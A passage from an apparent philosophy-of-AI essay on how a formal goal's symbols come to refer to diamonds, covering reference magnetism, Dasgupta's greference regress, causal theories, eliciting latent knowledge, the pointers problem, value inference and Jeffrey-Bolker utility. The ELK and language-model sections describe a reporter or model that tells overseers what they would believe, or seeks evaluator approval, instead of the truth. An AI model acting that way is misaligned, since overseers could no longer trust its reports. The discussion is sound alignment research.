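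The same remark can be useful between people. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, considers why "gold" refers to the chemical element and not to gold and fool's gold together. When speakers learned the facts, they judged that they had been talking about the element. This suggests that they already understood "gold" as something like "the natural kind that fits our description". Such a description can pick out the right thing once "natural" refers to naturalness. English speakers can rely on that reference, but someone writing a formal goal would first need something outside the axioms to connect N with naturalness.

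### Objections to reference magnetism

Chalmers uses this point against Lewis. Naturalness seems to matter for "mass", less for "weight", and hardly at all for "Canberra", and these differences follow what speakers expect the words to refer to. If naturalness could override the considered judgments of well-informed speakers, the results would be absurd. "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders, an example Chalmers tentatively credits to John Hawthorne. But if naturalness never overrides such judgments, most of its influence can come through what speakers mean. Lewis's external constraint might then be needed only to break ties, or even only to attach the word "natural" to naturalness. Chalmers finds this last picture pleasing but odd, and suspects that other things, such as conscious experience and patterns of inference, do most to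 determine what words refer to.

This objection is weaker for an agent that has only axioms, because the agent has no considered judgments for naturalness to override. But without such judgments, we also lose the main evidence for reference magnetism, which comes from people's judgments about words like "gold". It would be risky to assume that a theory supported by those judgments also holds for uninterpreted strings.

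Williams argues that Lewis's constraint could settle reference on the wrong things. The completeness theorem gives any consistent theory a model, and the objects in that model can be numbers. Each word of the theory then applies to a class of numbers that can be defined mathematically. If the physical world is complicated enough and the language simple enough, these definitions might be shorter than the physical definitions of cats and stones, in which case the constraint would make "cat" determinately refer to certain numbers.

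Drobňák replies that we can compare how natural two candidates are only if their definitions start from the same fundamental properties and relations. We therefore could not compare a candidate defined in arithmetic with one defined in physics. Readers of Lewis also disagree about how much his theory of meaning relies on naturalness. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* takes a middle position between the standard reading and one that gives naturalness a much smaller role. Sider notes that Lewis did not accept the simple account of meaning in "Putnam's Paradox" and used it only to show why naturalness was needed.

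If Williams's problem is real, formal goals are especially vulnerable to it. The diamond goal might have only a dozen predicates and a page of axioms, without the vast vocabulary and long history of use that English has, but it is supposed to describe the same complicated world.

Even without this problem, the theory works better for carbon than for many things people care about. Pruss (2014) considers words such as "conscious", "intention" and "wrong". If microphysics supplies the only fundamental vocabulary for the natural world, these words have extremely complex definitions, and many slightly different definitions will be about equally complex and fit people's use about equally well. Naturalness then gives little reason to favor one of these definitions over another. The word "button" may have this problem to a lesser degree, since buttons share a function but not a physical makeup.

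Other philosophers reject the metaphysics, some because they regard the distinction between natural and unnatural properties as a projection of human interests onto the world. Van Fraassen objects that Lewis turned Putnam's argument against realism into support for an even stronger realism, on which the world itself divides classes into natural and arbitrary ones. He thinks nobody needs this stronger realism to understand their own language. Lewis replies that physicists already claim to be discovering special properties when they list mass, charge and the rest, and that someone who treats all classifications as equal cannot explain what the list is for.

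### Dasgupta's rejoinder

Dasgupta accepts, for the sake of argument, that some properties are natural and asks why this should matter. He first pressed the question against realist metaphysics in general. Dasgupta, in *Realism and the Absence of Value*, calls it the problem of missing value, and suggests going back to a view like Goodman's, on which people project their categories onto a world that has none built in. In a draft of January 2026, he uses the same strategy to defend Putnam against Lewis:

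1. Call a property "gratural" if it stands to the natural properties as grue stands to green. Grue is gratural, and so is carbon\*.
2. Define a relation called greference. A word grefers to whatever best balances fit with use against graturalness. "Green" refers to green and grefers to grue.
3. Both relations exist, and both connect words with things. Lewis needs a reason why reference is the one that matters when we ask what somebody is talking about.
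4. Lewis could say that reference is a more natural relation than greference. But greference is more gratural than reference, and the question was why naturalness should count for more than graturalness.
5. Any further feature that is supposed to favour naturalness will have a counterpart that favours graturalness in the same way, so the question returns.
6. The regress stops only if it is a basic normative fact, with no further explanation, that people ought to go by reference. Only primitive normativity of this kind could privilege one relation over the other.

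Lewis's distinction between conforming to a constraint and stating it does not answer this argument, because Dasgupta does not need to reinterpret the word "natural". He can agree that one interpretation really conforms to Lewis's constraint and point out that another really conforms to the rival one.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), which discusses a similar problem about moral knowledge, suggests that simply accepting the basic normative fact would not end the regress. Even if we ought to do something, there is a twin of "ought" on which we ought not to, and we still have to decide which to follow. In the case of reference, there would be a twin norm in favour of greference.

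Another reply is that greference changes the subject. The question was what "green" refers to, and the existence of some other relation is irrelevant to that. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, discusses a reply of this kind, inspired by Jonathan Schaffer, to Dasgupta's earlier argument, and thinks the reply is premature. Some people might become surer with each black raven they see that the next one will not be black, and they might say that this is just what they mean by "reasonable". If we can answer only that we mean something else by the word, our own standard starts to look arbitrary.

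Sider therefore proposes that a claim is not objective if its truth value would change under another meaning that does the same job in the language and is at least as natural as the actual one. For example, people could use "martini" for any cocktail in a V-shaped glass or only for the traditional drink. Neither meaning is more natural, so there is no objective answer to whether an appletini is a martini. Now suppose there is exactly one lithium atom on Mars, and let "lithium-minus" apply to every lithium atom except that one. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but the claim is still objectively true because lithium-minus is much less natural than lithium. By the same standard, the possibility of interpreting "reference" as greference does not stop claims about reference from being objective.

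Dasgupta can object that the test relies on naturalness, whose value is in dispute. Sider accepts that the test may not persuade Dasgupta. He aims to show that someone who already believes in natural properties can consistently resist Dasgupta's argument, which is easier than convincing a sceptic. He seems to succeed, but his defence gives no independent reason to care about naturalness.

### What a goal's author needs

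An author who wants diamonds may not have to settle whether reference is better than greference. The author only needs the agent to make diamonds, and whether it does depends on which property its behaviour tracks.

Suppose the agent identifies carbon by using an instrument to measure the light atoms give off when heated. If nothing in the agent registers the date or which samples people have tested, it will treat new carbon the same way as old carbon, so it tracks carbon and not carbon\*. A philosopher could still say that the agent's symbol grefers to carbon\*, but this would not change which crystals the agent makes.

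Dasgupta could also define a twin of tracking, but here the reply that he has changed the subject is more convincing. The author already wants diamonds and is asking, in English, whether the agent will make them, which is not a question about the twin relation. The author also doesn't need a reason to prefer diamonds to their gerrymandered rivals, because the goal came from that preference.

This also limits how much Lewis's theory can help the author. If naturalness does make the symbol for carbon refer to carbon, an agent that made silicon crystals would be failing to achieve its goal, but that fact about reference would not stop it from making them. Nesov's agent acts on the proofs it finds, and it would find the same proofs whether its symbols referred to carbon, carbon\* or nothing.

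Naturalness could affect what an agent does if its designers built a preference for natural properties into the procedure that connects its symbols with its world-model. The procedure would then conform to the constraint instead of stating it. The designers would need a usable measure of naturalness. Work on "natural latents", summaries that different world-models may share, is one attempt to find such a measure.

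They would also have to check what the agent had come to track. They could not learn this from its record up to the day it received its goal, because carbon and carbon\* coincide on every sample tested by then. They could look inside the agent for anything that registers whether a sample is new, or give it a new piece of carbon and see what it does.

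## The view that causal contact with examples or people settles reference

Giving an agent a piece of carbon is a way to show it what a word refers to without a description. Many philosophers think people's words get their reference in much this way, through contact with samples and with other speakers. If they are right, someone specifying a goal might do better to point at diamonds than to define them.

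### Names and samples

In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to someone even when the description people attach to it fits somebody else. One of his examples is Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic, although Dedekind discovered them first. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits that description, these people would be talking about Dedekind, but they are saying something false about Peano. On Kripke's account, someone gave Peano the name, others picked it up, and a chain of speakers connects present uses of it with the man. Each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from.

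Putnam applied a similar idea to substances in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), shortly before his argument from model theory. He imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but differs chemically. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that "water" on Earth already referred only to H₂O, because people used the word for the liquid around them and anything else that was the same liquid. Causal links of this kind would fix reference whether or not anyone described them, and Lewis later used this point to answer the charge that a causal theory is "just more theory".

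Every sample belongs to many kinds, so pointing to one doesn't settle which kind is meant. A diamond is also a crystal, a gem and a piece of carbon. "The same kind of thing as this" covers sapphires if the kind is gems, and graphite if the kind is carbon. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because it is unclear whether the speaker names the stone as a diamond, as a gem or as carbon. Showing the agent a sapphire and a piece of graphite, and telling it that neither counts, would rule out gems and carbon. But no finite set of samples rules out every rival. Carbon\*, for instance, matches carbon on everything anyone has tested.

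Devitt and Sterelny suggest that the person who introduces a word has a general description in mind, such as "mineral". That helps someone whose word "mineral" already refers to minerals. An agent that starts with uninterpreted symbols needs something else to determine which kind a symbol refers to, such as Lewis's natural properties or its own way of classifying things.

### Whatever caused these pictures

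Suppose the author gives the agent a thousand photographs of diamonds and the goal of producing more of whatever caused them. Each photograph has many causes. A diamond reflected light, a lens focused it, a sensor turned it into numbers, and somebody chose the file for the training set. If any of these steps had not happened, the agent would not have received that picture. An agent that took the camera to be the cause would build cameras, and one that took the training set to be the cause might fill a disk with copies of it.

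The author could specify the cause that all the pictures share. This makes the problem worse if a single camera took them all, because the camera helped cause every picture, while each diamond appears in only a few. Using many cameras rules out the camera as the shared cause but not the training set, because any new picture the author adds also reaches the agent through the training set.

The author can do better by adding photographs of glass for contrast and labelling every picture "diamond" or "not diamond". The same cameras and selection process produced both groups, so neither explains why the labels differ. But the label "diamond" could still mean either that the picture shows a diamond or that the labeller believed it does. As long as the labeller makes no mistakes, the labels fit both meanings equally well.

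### A translator or a simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study the same ambiguity in an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond by operating many devices, and it searches for plans whose results will look good on camera. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and the footage so far and predicts the rest. Some plans keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others let a thief take it and put a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still there. To predict the footage correctly when this happens, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

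People can supply training answers only for situations they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would give all of those answers:

- A direct translator finds what corresponds to the diamond in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is on the pedestal.
- A human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

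When a plan would fool the camera, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. If the people who supplied the training answers made mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

Since the answers cannot distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for another feature that training could penalize. A penalty on complexity may not favour the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret what they see, while the translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But if the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, a rule for finding a diamond in that representation could be longer than a model of a person watching a video. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though they consider it more promising.

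*ELK prize results*, published by the Alignment Research Center in early 2022, reports on a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One winning proposal describes a series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then reports it safe. Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state has barely changed. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes such a predictor's state but greatly changes what it represents, so the translator's answers would change sharply too.

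These counterexamples show that a method could fail for some possible predictor, but not that real networks usually learn the simulator. Christiano and colleagues set themselves the harder task of finding a method that works in the worst case. For practical use, they suggest training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. They are most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. The reason may be that the person and the predictor are reasoning about the same world and the reporter matches up the right parts. This is close to the causal theory, since the same diamond would cause both the person's beliefs and the predictor's state. They admit that they can't yet define "reason" precisely enough to train on it.

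More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under a range of oversight standards and then, in deployment, asking it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will use what it knows, including things no actual evaluator could see. But the training examples come from imperfect evaluators, so they leave open whether the model will extrapolate to the truth or to what a somewhat more observant person would conclude.

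### The pointers problem

John Wentworth named the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). What people want depends on latent variables in their world-models, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. In Wentworth's example, someone ranks two possible worlds about equally based on pictures of each, because none of the pictures shows a genocide that is happening in one of them. That person would much prefer the world without the genocide. A goal built from such rankings would be about how the pictures look, although the person's preference is about what happens to people.

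The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's world-model. Some latent variables may have no counterpart. For example, someone who wants their grandmother's ghost to be at peace has a preference about something in their own world-model, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the environment corresponds to the ghost.

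Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as ontology identification. Causal contact provides part of a solution. A real diamond affects both the author's eyes and the agent's sensors, so both have the same thing to represent, but the agent's designers still have to find out which part of its world-model represents the diamond. They may also need to extend the concept to things unlike any of the examples. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses this using the example of a hot dog image classifier that is given a new combination of sausage and bread.

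### Inferring values from behaviour

An agent could instead watch what people do and work out what they value. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The usual methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that, without an assumption about how people go wrong, an agent can't work out their preferences from their behaviour, even if it favours the simplest explanation.

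They describe a person with a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so watching the person for longer would not help.

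Take a jeweller who tries to buy only diamonds but sometimes buys a good glass imitation. At least five pairs fit everything the jeweller does:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Values diamonds | Pursues what it values, but good imitations fool it |
| Values exactly the purchases the jeweller makes, glass included | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Values nothing | Makes those purchases whatever the reward is |
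| Disvalues exactly the purchases the jeweller makes | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Disvalues diamonds | Pursues the opposite of what it values, and good imitations fool it |

Every reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy. An agent that treated every reward function as possible would have no safe option, because whatever it did, under some reward function it would fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

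Choosing the simplest pair does not single out the first row. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows consist of the policy and a short instruction, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The last row only reverses two signs in the first, so simplicity cannot be used to tell someone who loves diamonds from someone who hates them. This argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short.

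The claim that the first row is more complex than the second is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. A realistic pair has to specify how strong each bias is and, for example, why irrelevant numbers have more effect on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so a realistic pair seems to require information that is not in the behaviour.

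Yet people judge one another's values all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation, and that an agent would need some of these too. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so an agent can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. This could serve as a normative assumption, and it would narrow the possibilities a good deal. But the agent would have to be given it, because people's behaviour alone does not establish that they are rational in this way.

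The theorem also does not cover evidence from inside the head. The jeweller's brain might contain one process that recognizes diamonds and another that triggers purchases in response, which would count against the row on which the jeweller values nothing. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* discusses a similar proposal, which would ideally define an AI's utility function from direct data about brains. The proposal would still need a rule for which brain processes count as valuing something. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, lists this among the unsolved philosophical problems of value learning, since it is unclear how a system's physical or computational structure determines the content of its values.

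### A person inside the definition

Two formal proposals use a person's own conclusions instead of inferring values from behaviour. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic idea, which is to define the utility of a world as how good one would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The definition then has to single out a person and a process of reflection, and the person can work out what counts as a diamond. Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity.

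#### Christiano's proposal

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the approach mathematically precise:

1. Record a person's experiences and responses in great detail.
2. Define the person as the simplest program that gives the recorded responses to the recorded experiences.
3. Define a setting in which this program receives the experiences of someone with a safe place to think, as much time as they want and a computer of unlimited power.
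4. Let the agent's utility be the number that the person finally produces. The person could, for instance, use the computer to find the real universe among all the computable ones and rate what the agent does there.

Nobody ever runs this computation. Like the agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe, this agent has to reason about a quantity it cannot calculate. It might notice that the definition concerns a human being and learn about the computation's likely outcome by talking to real people.

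The proposal assumes that the simplest program that fits the recordings also behaves like the person in new situations. But a finite set of recordings also fits programs that later behave differently from the person, just as "grue" fits every green emerald observed so far. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described some ways this could go wrong. The shortest program might describe a whole universe and a location in it, and so fail to isolate the person. That universe might also contain a far more powerful agent that is simulating the person. Such an agent could reproduce every recording and then control everything that follows, including the final number.

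Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible". He later preferred a definition based on what people actually conclude in the real world, after they have safety and time to think. This avoids having to define a hypothetical person, but the agent can influence real people, so the definition must give the agent no reason to tamper with their thinking.

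#### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's 2022 proposal, QACI, locates a person through a file on a computer. According to *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, which defends the plan, it is harder to point at diamonds in physics than at a piece of data causally connected to a human.

To set up the goal, someone stores a question file, a long string of bits that should occur nowhere else. A person receives it and later saves an answer. The agent's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define this as follows:

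1. Consider all the universes that a quantum computer could simulate, and give simpler ones more weight.
2. Look for states of these universes that contain the file. For this, use pairs of programs in which one splits a state into the file and everything else, and the other puts a file back in. Short and fast programs get more weight.
3. Locate two other large pieces of data in the same way, one from before the question and one from after it. They might include the agent's code and a copy of Wikipedia, and they help to identify the right universe and time.
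4. Replace the question with another of the same length, such as a request for a good way of scoring the agent's possible actions.
5. Search the future of the altered universe for the answer, which ends in a signature that the agent cannot afford to compute.
6. Read the answer as a mathematical function that scores actions, and combine the scores from all the places where the file might be. The agent picks an action that it expects to score highly.

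Putnam's permutations are less of a problem here, because the definition contains the file's actual bits and doesn't need a word that refers to them. But the definition still has to specify what counts as a universe containing those bits. A contrived program can extract any string from a rock if the string is written into the program. Such a program has to be about as long as the string, so a longer file makes this kind of false match less likely to outweigh the true matches. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* concedes that a given extraction method would return garbage in nearly all other worlds, and relies on the successful cases to outweigh the noise.

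Copies are another problem. If the search finds a backup of the question file that nobody reads, changing the backup will not change the answer. An adversary could also plant copies to supply the answers. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by favouring the matching states closest in time, and otherwise rely on their data being distinctive enough.

Even a perfect search would find only the files. The person is identified as whoever causes the answer, so if a colleague sat down at the computer that day, the colleague's views would decide the goal. Both proposals also take the answer at face value, which is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense because it treats what a person writes under certain conditions as free of the errors that matter.

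### Goals in ordinary words

Leading AI developers now state goals in prose and train their models to follow them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent. Under this guidance, OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Like the two formal proposals, this approach defers to people, but it relies on the words "intent" and "value" to refer to the right things.

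The symbols of Nesov's proof-searching agent have no history, but a language model's words come from text written by people who have seen diamonds and have intentions. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether this is enough for its words to refer.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, which connects language with something outside it. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the islanders, though it has never seen the things the messages are about. When the other islander, facing a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Many current models also learn from images and operate computers, so the argument no longer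 applies to them directly.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with Kripke's example. Someone who has only heard the name "Peano" in passing, and believes nothing true about him, can still use it to refer to him. Reference depends on the history of the word, and the text that a model learns from has the right history. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy (2024) accept this for a narrow class of expressions, such as names, but warn against extending it to language in general. Kripke also requires each speaker to intend to keep the reference used by the speaker they learned the word from, and it is no easier to settle whether a language model has such intentions than whether its words refer.

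Mandelkern and Linzen seem to have the stronger argument about names. Most people have never met Peano either, and they rely on the same chain of texts. But this does little to show that a model will follow its instructions. A human simulator that wrongly answers "yes, the diamond is on the pedestal" may still be using "diamond" to refer to the real diamond. Christiano and colleagues worried that, as language models improve, it would become harder to tell whether they use words to express their own beliefs or to predict what a person would say. Likewise, a model could use "human intent" to refer to exactly what people intend, but have learned in training to seek whatever its evaluators approve of.

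## The view that a goal need not be a function of complete worlds

If causal contact or natural properties attach the word "diamond" to diamonds, an ideal agent could count the diamonds in a possible world from a complete description of it. Many researchers assume that every goal works like this, as a function that gives each complete world a score. Abram Demski rejects this assumption in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), arguing that an agent can value events it can think about, such as "someone presses the button today", without considering a complete world.

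### Three assumptions about utility

Demski calls the opposing view "reductive utility" and divides it into three tenets:

1. A world is a physical configuration of the universe. There is some basic stuff, such as quarks, and a list of independent facts about that stuff determines everything else.
2. A utility function assigns a number to each world. An agent that knew every fact on the list could not still be unsure how good the world was.
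3. The utility function is computable. Given the list, a program can work out the world's utility as precisely as anyone asks, and then stop.

The second tenet makes a goal hard to specify. If worlds are configurations of quarks and the goal is about diamonds, the utility function has to include a procedure for identifying diamonds in those configurations.

The third tenet rules out some goals that look simple. Suppose the button goal is worth 10 if somebody presses the button on any day, and −10 if nobody ever does. A world can be written as an infinite row of digits, with a 1 for each day that has a press and a 0 for every other day. A program can read the row until it finds a 1 and then print 10, but on a row of zeros it never finds one. If it stopped after a thousand zeros and printed −10, it would be wrong about a world in which the first press comes on day 5,000. So no program computes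 this utility function. The late press in nonstandard models depends on the same fact, that no finite number of days without a press rules out a later press.

Someone who accepts reductive utility can welcome this result, because goals of this form lead to paradoxes. Demski would rather not exclude such goals, since people may have preferences like this.

### Values for events

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who soon afterwards gave it a set of axioms. Its basic objects are events, which philosophers also call propositions. From events A and B, the agent can form "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Every event except the impossible one has a probability P and a value V. When A and B cannot both happen, the values obey an averaging rule:

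V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The value of "A or B" is thus the average of the two values, weighted by how likely each event is.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the rule with a swim that may bring on cramp. Suppose a swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with it, and one swim in ten brings on cramp. The swim is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The −20 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown.

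The statistician Leonard Savage used "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome, something with a fixed value of its own. Broome objects that the swim's value always depends on what might follow from it. Savage's theory therefore requires very detailed outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not detailed enough, because lemonade is better in hot weather. Adding "in hot weather" is still not enough if it matters whether a friend who loves lemonade is there to share it. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can stop at any level of detail, because the value of a coarse event is already an average over the finer ones.

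Bolker's axioms go further and require that every event divides into smaller ones. One can always divide an event by specifying the result of a coin toss, and then of another. So no event describes everything, and the agent has no complete worlds to evaluate. Broome still thinks of events as sets of possible worlds, but points out that no event in the theory can contain just one world.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the theory as a good starting point for describing agents that are part of the world they reason about. The paper emphasizes that the agent's own actions are events like any others, and that the agent can leave out whatever it considers impossible. Savage's agent, by contrast, must rank every way of pairing circumstances with outcomes, including an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

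### The button, one day at a time

The averaging rule lets an agent evaluate the button goal without reading an infinite row of digits. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to nobody ever pressing the button, 1/4 to a first press on day 0, 1/8 to a first press on day 1, 1/16 to day 2, and so on.

If day 0 passes without a press, the agent drops that day's 1/4. Later days still have 1/4 between them, and "never" still has 1/2. The chance of a press at some time is now 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. The averaging rule gives the expected utility:

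[1/4 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10)] / [1/4 + 1/2] = −10/3

Each further day without a press halves the share left for later days. After n such days it is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the chance of a press at some time is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). If p is that chance, the expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10.

| Days without a press | Share left for later days | Chance of a press at some time | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
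| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

On day 0, pressing the button is worth 10 and leaving it alone is worth −3.33, so the agent presses it. The utility function on infinite rows is still uncomputable, but the agent never has to use it.

Demski offers this only as an example of coherent updating. It does not resolve the procrastination paradox, in which an agent can keep putting off pressing the button. Demski would base the full theory on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

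### How much the intended structure still matters

On this view, the author of a goal does not have to single out one structure for the whole universe. If two structures differ only in ways that none of the agent's events describe, the agent's values are the same whichever is real. An agent that thinks about stones and safes can have a goal about diamonds before anyone has decided whether matter consists of particles or fields.

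But unintended structures do not disappear completely. Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that any collection of events that can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" has the same form as some collection of sets. So one can always construct "worlds" from the events, each a complete and consistent choice of which events happen. In the button example, one of these worlds includes "a press at some time" but no press on day 0, day 1, day 2 or any other ordinary day. This is the late press from the nonstandard models. Demski's agent does not have to give this world a score, but it can still give weight to such a press through its probabilities.

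The averaging rule combines two events at a time, so it does not require the chances of a press on each of the infinitely many days to add up to the chance of a press at some time. Zoltan Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) uses probabilities that are only finitely additive, meaning that they need to add up correctly only for finitely many events. An agent with such probabilities could give "a press at some time" a chance of 3/4 while its chances for all the ordinary days add up to 1/2. However many days passed without a press, its chance of a press still to come would stay above 1/2, and its expected utility would stay above 0, although in the table it falls towards −10. The author can prevent this by requiring the chances for the ordinary days to add up to the whole chance of a press. Like the ω-rule, this requirement presupposes that the author knows which days are the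 ordinary ones.

The agent's preferences also do not determine its probabilities. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains that preferences that satisfy only the averaging condition are too varied for the theory, and that a further condition, impartiality, ensures that some P and V represent them. To test whether two equally good events are equally likely, one joins each by "or" to a third event that is better or worse, and checks whether the two combinations are still equally good. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whichever third event one uses.

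Even then, more than one P and V may fit. The agent in the button example gives "ever" and "never" a chance of 1/2 each, with values of 10 and −10. Suppose a second agent gives "ever" a chance of 3/4 and a value of 10, and "never" a chance of 1/4 and a value of −30. If its other probabilities change in proportion, it ranks every event exactly as the first agent does, even though it is more confident of a press and more averse to there never being one. Broome reports that the probabilities are unique if the agent's values have no upper or lower limit, and other authors get uniqueness by adding axioms about belief. The ambiguity doesn't matter to a designer who writes P and V into the agent directly, but anyone trying to infer a person's goals from their preferences faces it in addition to the ambiguities that Mindermann and Armstrong found.

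### Kosoy's criticisms

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed Demski's essay and found the framework interesting but the case for it weak. Kosoy agrees that a goal should not have to be about quarks, but argues that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory at most hints at how to avoid this, because it takes the events as given. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its events and how observations change their values. It would also need a proof that agents built this way behave well. This criticism seems right, and it is especially serious for a formal goal, because its author has to write the events down in some language.

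Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would prefer to understand the computable ones properly before generalizing. One problem is that a goal like the button goal may have no best plan. If each day of delay made the press slightly more valuable, pressing on any day would be worse than pressing on the next, but never pressing would be worst. Demski accepts this and hopes to prove limits on how badly an agent does, without requiring it to find an optimal plan.

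Valuing events doesn't always make the calculation possible either. The halving shares in the button example are easy to add up, but Kosoy instead imagines choosing a computer program at random, by tossing a coin for each of its digits. Somebody then presses the button on day n only if the program halts after n steps. One can calculate the chance of a press on any particular day by checking what programs do in that many steps. But the chance that the button is ever pressed is the chance that a random program ever halts, which is known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can calculate it to every desired precision. An agent with these beliefs therefore couldn't calculate the expected utility of the button goal, even though the goal depends only on events.

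Kosoy's remaining criticism is that one can keep a utility function without defining it in terms of quarks, because the function can stay in the ontology in which its author defined it. Someone who cares about people has some description of what counts as a person, perhaps with vague boundaries, and their utility function applies to whatever fits that description. Physics later adds a more detailed account of how people and other familiar things behave. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, offers a different way to keep a utility function.

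Demski replied that people do not seem to have one fixed ontology for their values. A person may sometimes think like an economist and count only the satisfaction of individuals, and at other times think in terms of good and bad "energy" between people. Combining the two takes philosophical effort, and Demski sees no reason to assume that this effort will ever produce a function of one fixed set of objects. Kosoy answered that this is a fact about people, whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. An AI could learn how those preferences change without the theory of ideal agents having to predict it.

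Kosoy's argument is stronger for the diamond goal, since whoever writes that goal can define a utility function over stones. Demski's point matters more for an agent that is supposed to adopt someone's values as a whole. Demski later acknowledged having combined separate claims for illustration. Beliefs and values can both apply to events without worlds, which makes it less strange for an agent to have preferences that no computable function of worlds would represent. One can accept any of these claims and still use utility functions for many purposes.

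### From structures to concepts

None of this determines what the agent's events are about. The averaging rule constrains only how events combine, and Putnam's permutations leave that unchanged. An agent whose "diamonds" referred to a pebble and a coin could therefore obey the rule just as well.

The question becomes more manageable, because the author can ask which of the agent's events corresponds to there being diamonds instead of which structure for the whole universe the goal describes. But the question is still about reference, and the answer now depends on the agent's concepts. If the agent has only a concept that covers carbon\*, its preferences can be coherent and still lead it to make silicon crystals.

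In 2021 Demski discussed this problem in *The Pointers Problem*, a commentary on Wentworth's essay of the same name, using depression as an example. Many people think of depression as a hidden condition that causes various symptoms. Many psychologists believe it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no hidden condition behind them. An AI that modeled only the symptoms and the links between them might therefore have nothing in its world-model that corresponds to "depression", although people want it to relieve depression. The AI should not settle for convincing people that they are cured.

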